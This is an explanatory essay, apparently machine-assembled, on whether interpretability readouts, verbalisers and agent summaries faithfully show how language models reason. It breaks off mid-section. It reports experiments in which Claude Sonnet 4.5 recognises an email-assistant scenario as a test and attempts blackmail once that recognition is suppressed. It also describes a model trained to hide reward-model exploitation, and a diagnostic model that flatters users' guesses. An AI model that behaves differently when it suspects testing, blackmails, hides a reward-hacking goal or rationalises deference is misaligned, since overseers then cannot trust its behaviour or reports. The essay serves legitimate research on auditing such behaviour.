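# Can visible summaries of a model's internal state show how it reasons?

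## What is a model's state, and what makes a summary of it faithful?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes each next word by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at those numbers directly. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers do. Some of its methods turn them into something readable, such as a ranked list of words or a paragraph of English. Commercial AI products offer other readable accounts, including the reasons a model gives, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the to-do list a coding agent updates as it works.

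A doctor who gets a suggested diagnosis from a model would want a summary to show what the diagnosis is based on, and a company about to release a model would want one to show whether the model behaves well only when the situation looks like a test. A fluent summary reads the same whether or not it matches what happened inside the model, so judging it takes some knowledge of what the model's internal state contains.

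### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its one job is to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. That is enough to write whole texts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, break the probability of a text into a chain of one-token predictions. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, the chain is:

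$$P(a,b,c)=P(a)\times P(b\mid a)\times P(c\mid a,b)$$

Each token in the text occupies one position. For each position the model looks up a starting list of numbers, the token's embedding, and from then on it keeps a running list there, the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers. Every layer takes the stream as input, calculates something from it and adds the result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

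$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two added terms come from the layer's two parts, attention (MHA) and a feed-forward network (FFN). An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one position, such as $h_\ell$.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head gives weights only to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from them, and adds this to the stream. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as a bank of pattern detectors, in which each detector that responds to the current stream adds its own list of numbers to it.

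After the last layer the model rescales the stream at the last position (LN, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts on the next one. The probabilities come from the last position because only that position can use the entire text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model in that paper, Gaperon, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the stream at each position. Recording the stream after every layer gives 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 million for a thousand-token text.

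The numbers in the residual stream are hard to interpret individually, as well as numerous. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that if someone rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the numbers would change but the model would behave identically. The 17th number in the list therefore has no meaning of its own. Any meaning lies in directions, which are combinations of many numbers. The paper also estimates that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons (the single units of the feed-forward networks) as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons have to share the stream.

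### What an agent adds

A language model by itself only produces text. A language agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and carries out some of what the model writes. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes agents by their memory (a working memory for the current task and a long-term store), the actions they can take, and the procedure that picks the next action. Actions can be external, such as running a command, or internal, such as looking something up in memory. *Agents in the Large* (2026) still describes agents this way. Observations update the state of the task, and the procedure keeps choosing actions until the objective is complete.

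*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts instructions, definitions of the available tools, rules about which folders the agent may change, and the current directory. The model then either answers or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, Codex runs the tool, appends the output to all the earlier text, and calls the model again. One of the built-in tools updates a written plan. In each call, the model has only the material Codex sends, so this growing text (the context) and the files the agent has changed carry the task forward from one call to the next.

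Users can't read all of that text. When the model reasons before a tool call, Codex receives a short summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. Codex sends both back with the next request, so a user who reads the summary sees only part of what the next step depends on.

A model can take in only so many tokens at once, so on long tasks Codex uses compaction, which replaces the conversation with something shorter. In an early version, the model wrote a readable summary and Codex used it as the new input. This summary was unusual because it replaced the conversation in the agent's context instead of describing it, so the agent lost anything the summary left out. The current version returns a list that includes another encrypted item.

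### State, dynamics and projection

A system's *state* is whatever determines the probabilities of its possible next steps. It doesn't determine the step itself, because the program draws each token at random. Inside a model, the state consists of activations. For an agent, it also includes the context, the memory and the plan.

*Dynamics* is the rule by which the state at one step produces the state and the action at the next. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) writes the dynamics of a transformer as a recurrence, in effect $R' = R + f(R)$. Here $R$ holds the residual streams of all positions before a layer, $f(R)$ is what the layer computes from them, and $R'$ is what the next layer receives. The state includes all positions because attention in the next layer also draws on earlier ones. A tool that reads a single activation therefore starts with only part of the state.

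A *projection* is any map from the full state to a smaller description that someone can read. This meaning is looser than the one in linear algebra, where a projection is a linear map that changes nothing when applied a second time. Elhage and colleagues also use the word somewhat loosely, for the linear map by which a layer takes its input from the stream. In the broad sense used here, a matrix, a trained network or a person taking notes can be a projection. A projection always discards something, because there are fewer descriptions than states and some states must share one.

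In an invented example, a system's state is a pair of numbers, position and drift, and its next position is their sum. A screen shows only the position. It correctly shows 3 for both (3, +1) and (3, −1), but the first state leads to position 4 and the second to position 2. A viewer therefore can't predict the next position from the screen, even though the screen is accurate.

With $F$ for the dynamics and $\pi$ for the projection, the general condition is short. A display determines its own next value only if

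$$\pi(s)=\pi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(F(s))=\pi(F(s'))$$

for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$. The screen violates it. Adding the drift to the screen would help. So would patience, if the drift stays constant: a viewer who saw 2 and then 3 can work out that 4 comes next. A sequence of partial displays can hold information that no single one does, though only to the extent that the hidden part holds still.

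A summary of a real system can omit part of the state that determines what the system does next. Sumers and colleagues describe a thermostat that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wrote as a set of rules. One rule turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees *and* the furnace is off. The thermostat's owner can't tell from a wall display of 68 degrees whether that rule applies, but can read the rules and learn that the furnace's state also matters. A language model has billions of parameters in place of rules, so its users often can't identify what a display has omitted, and so can't look it up.

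### Where a visible summary comes from

Summaries of a model's state differ most in what produces them.

| Summary | What produces it | Its raw material |
|---|---|---|
| Outside readout | A calculation by a separate tool | Activations |
| Trained verbaliser's description | A language model trained to describe activations in sentences | Activations |
| Self-report | The model itself, in answer to a question | The context, plus whatever access the model has to its own activations |
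| Written reasoning (chain of thought) | The model itself, before its answer | The same |
| Agent record | The agent program and the model together | Plans, tool results, notes in memory |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens, an outside readout that lists words an activation disposes the model to produce. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a natural language autoencoder, which contains a trained verbaliser.

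*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2026) describes a trade-off among these sources. Anyone can ask a model about itself, on any subject, but the answer isn't guaranteed to be faithful. Careful analysis of the model's mechanism is faithful but takes experts a great deal of manual work. Trained explainers fall somewhere in between.

Written reasoning and any plan the agent keeps in its context are part of the model's state as well as accounts of it, because every later token can depend on them. A readout normally goes only to a researcher and doesn't affect what the model does next. A researcher can test whether a plan matters by editing it and running the agent again, but testing a readout in the same way requires changing the model's activations.

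### Faithful, plausible and made up

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the behaviour. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to give reasons for another model's decisions. It is trained to produce reasons that people would find good, and nothing in its training connects those reasons to the other model's calculation. They then imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a clumsy one would at least put the judge on guard.

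Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because a person who could see that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against correct answers, since a model that makes a mistake needs an explanation of that mistake, even if the explanation sounds silly. Their argument about ratings holds for large commercial models, whose mechanisms nobody knows. It doesn't hold for the very small transformers that Elhage and colleagues took apart by hand, because people can compare an explanation of those models with a known mechanism.

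They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will differ from the model on some inputs. Critics can therefore always find a counterexample, and we learn little from one. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task, and type of input.

One kind of failure is a *post-hoc rationalisation*, a reason that is composed after the behaviour it explains and did not produce it. Li discusses a model that tends to change its diagnoses to match the user's guess, even when the clinical evidence supports a different diagnosis. A faithful account would mention the guess. If the model cites the patient's symptoms instead, its account is a rationalisation even if the patient has every symptom listed. Another kind of failure is a *confabulation*, a false statement, made without intent to deceive,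 that fills a gap in the information the speaker can access. In a typical example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text mentions a historical dynasty, and the verbaliser's description names a particular king whom the text never mentions.

Li's essay sets a demanding standard for self-reports. A model's description of itself must be accurate, and the description and the model's behaviour must each causally affect the other. If developers train the diagnostic model to stop deferring to users, its description of itself should change to match. If they train it only to *state* that it ignores users' suggestions, it should begin to ignore them. Li credits another researcher, Sam Marks, with the objection that training might break whatever mechanism lets the model report on itself, so the expected change would not appear. Li accepts that a model could count as introspective without passing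 under every kind of training, but still considers causality desirable.

The last part of the standard is *privileged access*. A model $M_1$ has privileged access if it describes itself better than another model $M_2$ can describe $M_1$, where $M_2$ has the same resources for training and answering and can also see $M_1$'s inputs and outputs. The resources must be equal because $M_1$ could answer correctly without inside knowledge, by running itself on a few examples and reporting the pattern in its outputs. $M_2$ could report the same pattern by running $M_1$ on the same examples.

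### Five tests

Faithfulness is hard to measure as a whole. It is easier to assess a summary's accuracy, coverage, causal use, source and predictive value separately. A summary can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A summary is *accurate* if its statements are true. The invented screen is entirely accurate, and the diagnostic model's list may also be accurate as a list of symptoms. Accuracy is easiest to check for claims about the model's input text, because anyone can reread it. Claims about what a model "believes" are much harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

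*Coverage* concerns what a summary leaves out. A Codex user may read an accurate summary of the model's reasoning but not the encrypted block next to it, which goes back to the model. Omissions are hard to find by reading the summary carefully, because they leave no trace in it. One way to detect them is to test what Jacovi and Goldberg describe as sufficiency, by keeping only the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the model still makes the same decision. If it does not, the explanation left out something that mattered.

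A summary passes the test of *causal use* if changing the item it shows changes behaviour as predicted. Such a deliberate change is called an *intervention*. In the invented system, someone could change the stored position from 3 to 7 and check that the next one is 8 or 6. Painting a 7 on the glass would not test this, because the stored position would stay the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an equivalent test on a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of that line pointed to a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to point to a mouse, used a second network to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped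 rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked about half the time. A large enough addition will disrupt any model's output, so the evidence is the shift towards mice, which the edit predicted. The description partly passes on causal use but fails on accuracy, because it also mentions a "Foolish poetry!" heading that was not in the prompt.

*Source* is whether the summary comes from the state or from a guess based on the text. Li gives the example of a model that reads "Paris is the capital of" and then has to say which words mattered most for its next word. The model can correctly answer "Paris" and "capital" rather than "the", but anyone who knows English could do the same without access to the model. The natural check is to compare the summary with what an outsider could produce from the text alone, and privileged access is the strict version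 of this check for self-reports. The problem is less obvious with verbalisers. A verbaliser receives the activation, but it may use it only to recover the nearby words and then reason from them as any reader would. This shortcut is called *text inversion*. The resulting description comes from the state in a literal sense but adds no information beyond the transcript.

A summary has *predictive value* if it helps to predict the model's next step. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a test called forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation and try to guess the model's decision. Their accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a second group that sees only the input, because many decisions are easy to guess without the explanation. Even accurate guesses do not show that the explanation describes the process the model used. A program that adds position and drift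 and a program that looks up the answer in a table will give the same answer at every step, so a description of the addition would predict the table's answers just as well.

A summary can also help people do better at their own task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional tool that highlights words in the model's input. The tool highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when content words are highlighted, and they are right to, because those answers are correct. The tool improves their decisions even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

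## What do lists of words read from activations show, and what do they miss?

The simplest readouts, called lenses, turn one activation into a ranked list of words. They all apply the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses only after its last layer, to an activation from an earlier layer. Lenses differ in how they handle the layers they skip.

### Three lenses

The *logit lens* takes the stream after a middle layer, rescales it and multiplies it by $W_U$ as though that layer were the last. This gives each token a logit, which is its score before the softmax. The method often works near the end of the model, because each layer adds to the stream and a late activation already resembles the final one. The results get worse in earlier layers, because the model may store a concept along a different direction from the one that makes it output the word.

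An invented model shows how the logit lens can rank one word first when the model goes on to output another. The model's residual stream has two numbers and its vocabulary has two words, "cat" and "dog", with unembedding directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). After a middle layer, the activation is (2, 0). Without the rescaling, the logit lens gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 0, so it ranks "cat" first. But the later layers swap the two axes by adding (−2, 2) to the stream. The final activation is (0, 2), and the model outputs "dog".

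The *tuned lens* corrects for this by fitting a linear map for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. In the invented model, the map would learn the swap. Real prompts are harder because they can require unspoken intermediate steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to a spider and then to 8. A map fitted to final outputs does best by reading out "8", even at a layer where the model has only got as far as the spider. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* ("the workspace paper") reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead on such prompts, and rates it as less useful than the logit lens for that reason.

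The workspace paper introduced a third tool, the *Jacobian lens*, which measures cause and effect. If someone nudges an activation at one layer and position, the final activations at that position and at all later ones shift a little. A Jacobian is the matrix that records how far each final number shifts per unit of nudge to each original number. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

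$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge, $t'$ is the position where its effect appears, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The result is one matrix per layer, which takes the place of all the skipped layers in the readout:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

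If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this formula is the logit lens. In the invented model a nudge to the first number moves the second one, and the reverse, so

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the Jacobian lens puts "dog" on top.

Because the lens averages over contexts, its list describes which words an activation tends to make the model output in general, not necessarily what the model does with the activation in a particular context. Suppose the later layers swap the axes in only half of all contexts. Every entry of $J$ is then ½, the product is (1, 1), and the lens ranks "cat" and "dog" equally, although in any given context the model outputs just one of them.

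Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, and their responses are collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one response, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the Jacobian's advantage over the tuned lens. The tuned lens is a fitted map that learns correlations, so if an activation represents basketball, the map also picks up whatever later layers usually compute from basketball. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation holds at the moment.

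He also points out that much of the measured gain over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later positions. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball at once, but "basketball" is unlikely to be the very next word, so a lens that measures only effects on the next word will tend to miss it. The method works almost as well with ten prompts as with a thousand.

### The J-space

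The Jacobian lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction, which is that token's row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. In the invented model, the direction for "dog" at the middle layer is (1, 0), the reverse of what the unembedding would suggest. A real model has more tokens than its stream has dimensions, so a researcher could build any activation from enough of these directions, and saying that an activation consists of them would be uninformative. The workspace paper therefore defines the *J-space* as the set of activations that someone can build from a few token directions, usually 25 at most, with no negative amounts. Any real activation then splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

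The remainder is by far the larger part. At typical positions in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 token directions improve the reconstruction more than random directions do. Together they account for at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what an equal number of random directions would explain. (Variance here measures how much activations differ from their average, so a description that explained all of it would rebuild them perfectly.)

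The lists also change with depth. In roughly the first third of the model, they look like noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they often include words for things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked the model to count to five while introspecting, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lists as it counted. In the last few layers, the lists contain just predictions of the next token.

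### Does the model reason with these words?

A list that contains "spider" at the right moment might only mirror work that the model does elsewhere. To find out, the researchers exchanged one concept for another inside the activation. They put the two token directions side by side in a matrix $V$, calculated how much of each the activation contained, and swapped the amounts:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),\qquad c=V^{\dagger}h$$

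The pair $c$ holds the two amounts, $\sigma$ exchanges them, and $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the amounts that fit best. The swap changes nothing in the activation outside those two directions. In the invented model, the activation (2, 0) contains 2 of "dog" and 0 of "cat". The swap turns it into (0, 2), the later layers turn that into (2, 0), and the model outputs "cat".

When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in Sonnet 4.5's activations on the prompt about webs, the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap made the matching answer the top-ranked one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps also worked on a planned rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", and "fight" appeared in the list before the model started the second line.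 When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", changing the earlier word to suit the new rhyme.

The spider result may have a less interesting explanation. The "spider" direction might partly encode "8", and the "ant" direction "6", in which case the swap only inserted the answer. The researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself at different depths. The concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier, which this explanation does not predict.

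Nanda finds this persuasive for Anthropic's models. He and two students tried to reproduce it on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with less success. Swapping the answer worked better throughout than swapping the intermediate concept, which is what we would expect if the model found the answer in a single step. He suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that lie close together anyway. The rhyme experiment also failed to replicate, possibly because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model. Other results did replicate, including those on multilingual prompts and typing errors. So for now, the evidence that models reason in steps through these directions comes mostly from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

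The best reason not to dismiss the J-space for its small size comes from a test of whether any direction for "spider" would have worked equally well. The researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split it into its J-space part, which held about 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part redirected the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they also held the concept's J-space part at its original value, so that the rest could not feed back into it, the 28% fell to 6%.

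A model that has worked out "France" may use it for many purposes. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in several prompts, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original concept was weak in the J-space. It worked least well for number words, either because the model handles small numbers somewhere else or because it uses directions other than those for the number tokens.

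### What the model can do without it

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active token directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge sentiment, spot ungrammatical sentences, pick the odd one out, answer multiple-choice questions and copy answers out of a passage about as well as before. But its performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression, and its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

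Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts survive. The claim about recall needs qualifying, because scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were among those that dropped sharply, while scores on multiple-choice questions held up. The model may have lost the ability to produce facts that it could still recognise, but the experiment was not designed to test the two abilities separately.

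On school mathematics problems, suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think this is because the written text holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. This suggests that a model needs its J-space less when it can write things down, but it doesn't show that the written steps are faithful.

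One test came closer than the arithmetic and spider examples to what a company wants to know before it releases a model. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of the same executive's plan to shut it down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

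Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation for this result. Removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing "test", which would change what it writes next. He still expects that removing the model's unstated recognition of the test had some effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test. But the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the missing words.

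Nanda was more impressed by the results from a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. On unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication problem, the words "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared in the Jacobian lens at the start of the model's responses. They never appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden goal, and neither word appeared in the logit lens. Nanda cautions that such training tends to keep the trained topic active in a model all the time, so a goal that arose in some other way might be harder to see.

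### What the list leaves out

In the clearest demonstration of a gap, the model read the same short passage twice, each time after a different question. For one question, its task was to predict the next word, which had to have a certain property, such as being a past-tense verb. For the other, its task was to name that property, for instance by saying when the events took place. The researchers then checked whether the label ("past") was among the Jacobian lens's top words at each position in the passage.

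The word "past" appeared in the lists when the model was asked about the time of the events, but never when it was asked only for the next word, although it still continued in the past tense. A passage that called for an adjective gave the same result. The word "adjective" appeared at three positions under the direct question and at none under the next-word question, although the model supplied an adjective both times. The model used the property under both questions, but the property's name appeared in the lists only when the task required the name. A reader who saw no "past" in the next-word lists would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model had not registered the tense.

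A second experiment tested whether information outside the J-space bypasses it. Models that continue text with fixed line widths keep track of how many characters a line has so far. While Sonnet 4.5 continued such a text, no numbers appeared in the lists. The researchers swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties, but the model still broke its lines in the same place. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

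A word can also appear in the lists without causing the model's behaviour. In a test with Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" appeared about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it had to name an author. But the swap didn't stop the model from continuing the passage in fluent Spanish or from detecting a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The lists were accurate for every task, but showed the cause of the behaviour for only some of them. A reader can't tell which from the list, and the workspace paper offers no rule for predicting which tasks will use the J-space. It roughly distinguishes flexible reasoning from automatic processing, but that distinction is hard to apply to a new task before running the experiment.

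The lens has one direction per token, so it can also only be used to identify concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. Some concepts may be spread over so many tokens that nobody would recognise them.

Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. Nanda and his students found that on ambiguous lines, such as a sentence that might be the start of a poem, tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence" often appeared at the top of the list. When they pushed the activations away from the directions for those tokens, the model less often caught a pun or recognised that it was continuing a rhyme. Removing the directions had little effect, though, and the result is preliminary. Nanda suspects that models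 with mostly English vocabularies have something similar that no single token stands for.

Even when the words are right, the list doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe one spider with eight legs or eight spiders. The list can also include words the model hasn't read. After the single word "shark", it contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read a text naming 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the list after it had read only the first few, most before it had reached them. The researchers interpret these animal words as one idea, "animals". That seems right, but only a reader who knows the text would see it. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and the researchers don't know whether these contain noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content that people fail to recognise. Methods that translate activations into whole sentences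 avoid some of these problems, but more of their output is made up.

### Is there one workspace?

How much an auditor can infer from a list depends on whether all deliberate reasoning passes through the J-space. The workspace paper argues that the J-space resembles such a single shared place, an idea borrowed from global workspace theory. That theory describes the brain as many specialised processors working in parallel, plus a small shared workspace that broadcasts its contents to all of them.

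In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, assess the comparison and see many parallels, including limited capacity and the use of one concept for many tasks. Their main doubt about the evidence concerns *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing way a stimulus enters the workspace in the brain. They also think 25 active concepts is a lot, since people can hold about three or four items in mind. The J-space has no units of its own, because its directions use the same neurons as everything else. A transformer also lacks the loops that the brain uses to sustain a thought, although they accept that successive layers, and the text a model feeds back to itself, may partly make up for that.

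In response, Anthropic ran further experiments. In one, the researchers blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The researchers measured this without the lens, so the lens can't have produced the pattern. In another experiment, the model read lists of unrelated words, and only about six of them were present at any time, with one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to limited capacity, but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

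A third experiment was based on a human test of self-control. The model read a passage that hinted at France and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the early part of the workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. So the same word can have different roles at different depths, which a list for a single layer would not show.

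Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long study possible consciousness in AI systems. In their commentary, they write that there is strong evidence that some representations are available for both reasoning and report, but less conclusive evidence that these representations form one connected system. One group of directions might serve arithmetic and another storytelling, through largely separate mechanisms.

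Butlin and his co-authors raise a good objection to the evidence on broadcasting. Anthropic reports that far more of the network's components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary ones, in places by a factor of about a hundred. But the lens picks out directions because they influence later output, so it would be odd if they had little influence inside the model. The workspace paper goes further by identifying a small set of attention heads that copy J-space content between positions. When the researchers switched these heads off, 67% of the top 25 words survived in the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. Butlin and his co-authors reply that averages like these would look the same if each head carried only fragments of the J-space.

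This matters most to an auditor when a list contains no suspicious words. Their absence would be reassuring if all planning had to pass through one readable workspace, but much less so if the lens catches only some of several separate systems. The workspace paper does not claim that watching the J-space is enough, since a model could practise a bad habit until it ran automatically, just as it continues Spanish text without using the word "Spanish" in the J-space. Nanda also expects many false alarms, and would use the lens to generate hypotheses at the start of an investigation, then confirm them with other methods.

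### Pictures of a whole path

A lens gives one list of words per layer and position, so a long prompt yields many thousands of lists. A single picture of the activation's path as the model works is quicker to read. People usually draw it with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. Plotting the first two directions gives a flat map of the path. Even if the map shows a smooth curve and the two directions capture most of the variance, the model's reasoning may not follow that curve.

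A random walk produces the same picture. Take a path in which every step has the same length and a random direction, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Random directions in such a space are almost at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two points on the path is close to the number of steps between them. Principal component analysis depends only on the distances between points. All such walks therefore produce nearly the same map, up to rotation and reflection, even though their steps have nothing in common. For a long walk of $T$ steps, the position along component $k$ after $t$ steps, and the share of the variance that the component captures, come out as:

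$$x_k(t)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right),\qquad \text{share}_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

In this map of pure noise, the first component captures 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%, so the first two together capture 76%. With $\theta=\pi t/T$, the first two coordinates are proportional to $\cos\theta$ and $\tfrac12\cos2\theta$. Because $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, the points lie on a parabola, which appears on the map as a smooth arch.

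This is close to how a transformer works, since the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' updates. If all 32 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers in its stream added random updates of equal length, the first two components would still capture 61% and 15% of the variance. Activations at successive positions in a text can form a similar arch, even though they are not a running sum, because most texts change topic gradually. Positions near each other in the text then have similar activations and distant positions have different ones, and a path with that pattern tends to bend into an arch.

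Real updates differ in length and partly overlap in direction, so the formula is only a rough baseline. A researcher can get a better one by shuffling the order of the model's actual updates and drawing the map again. If the arch still appears, it is not evidence of the order in which the model did things. To test a claim that paths to right answers separate from paths to wrong ones, the researcher can shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" and see how often an equally wide gap appears by chance.

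The workspace paper contains a plot of a path that is better supported. Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, and the researchers tracked how high 21, 42 and 49 ranked in the Jacobian lens at each layer. All three rose together at first. Then 21 reached the top, 42 followed about eight percent of the model's depth later, and 49 reached it only in the last layers. Unlike an arch, this plot could have shown the wrong order, because each line stands for a number that the calculation requires. The researchers then replaced activations at different depths and found that each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown it. Nanda counts this among the strongest results in the paper, though his own arithmetic test on Qwen failed to reproduce it.

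## Can activations be translated into true sentences?

A verbaliser's sentences about an activation can show how ideas relate, which a ranked list of words can't. But the language model writing them can just as easily produce fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the activation.

Researchers have trained verbalisers in several ways. An activation oracle learns to answer questions about activations from examples whose answers the researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers, because it learns by turning activations into text and the text back into activations.

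### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an autoencoder from two copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the verbaliser, is prompted to describe an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder where the researchers insert the activation in place of a word's embedding. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, usually about 500 tokens in total. The other copy, the reconstructor, is cut off at the layer the activation came from and estimates the original activation from the description alone.

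Training makes the average squared distance between the activation $h$ and the guess as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the description and AR is the reconstructor.

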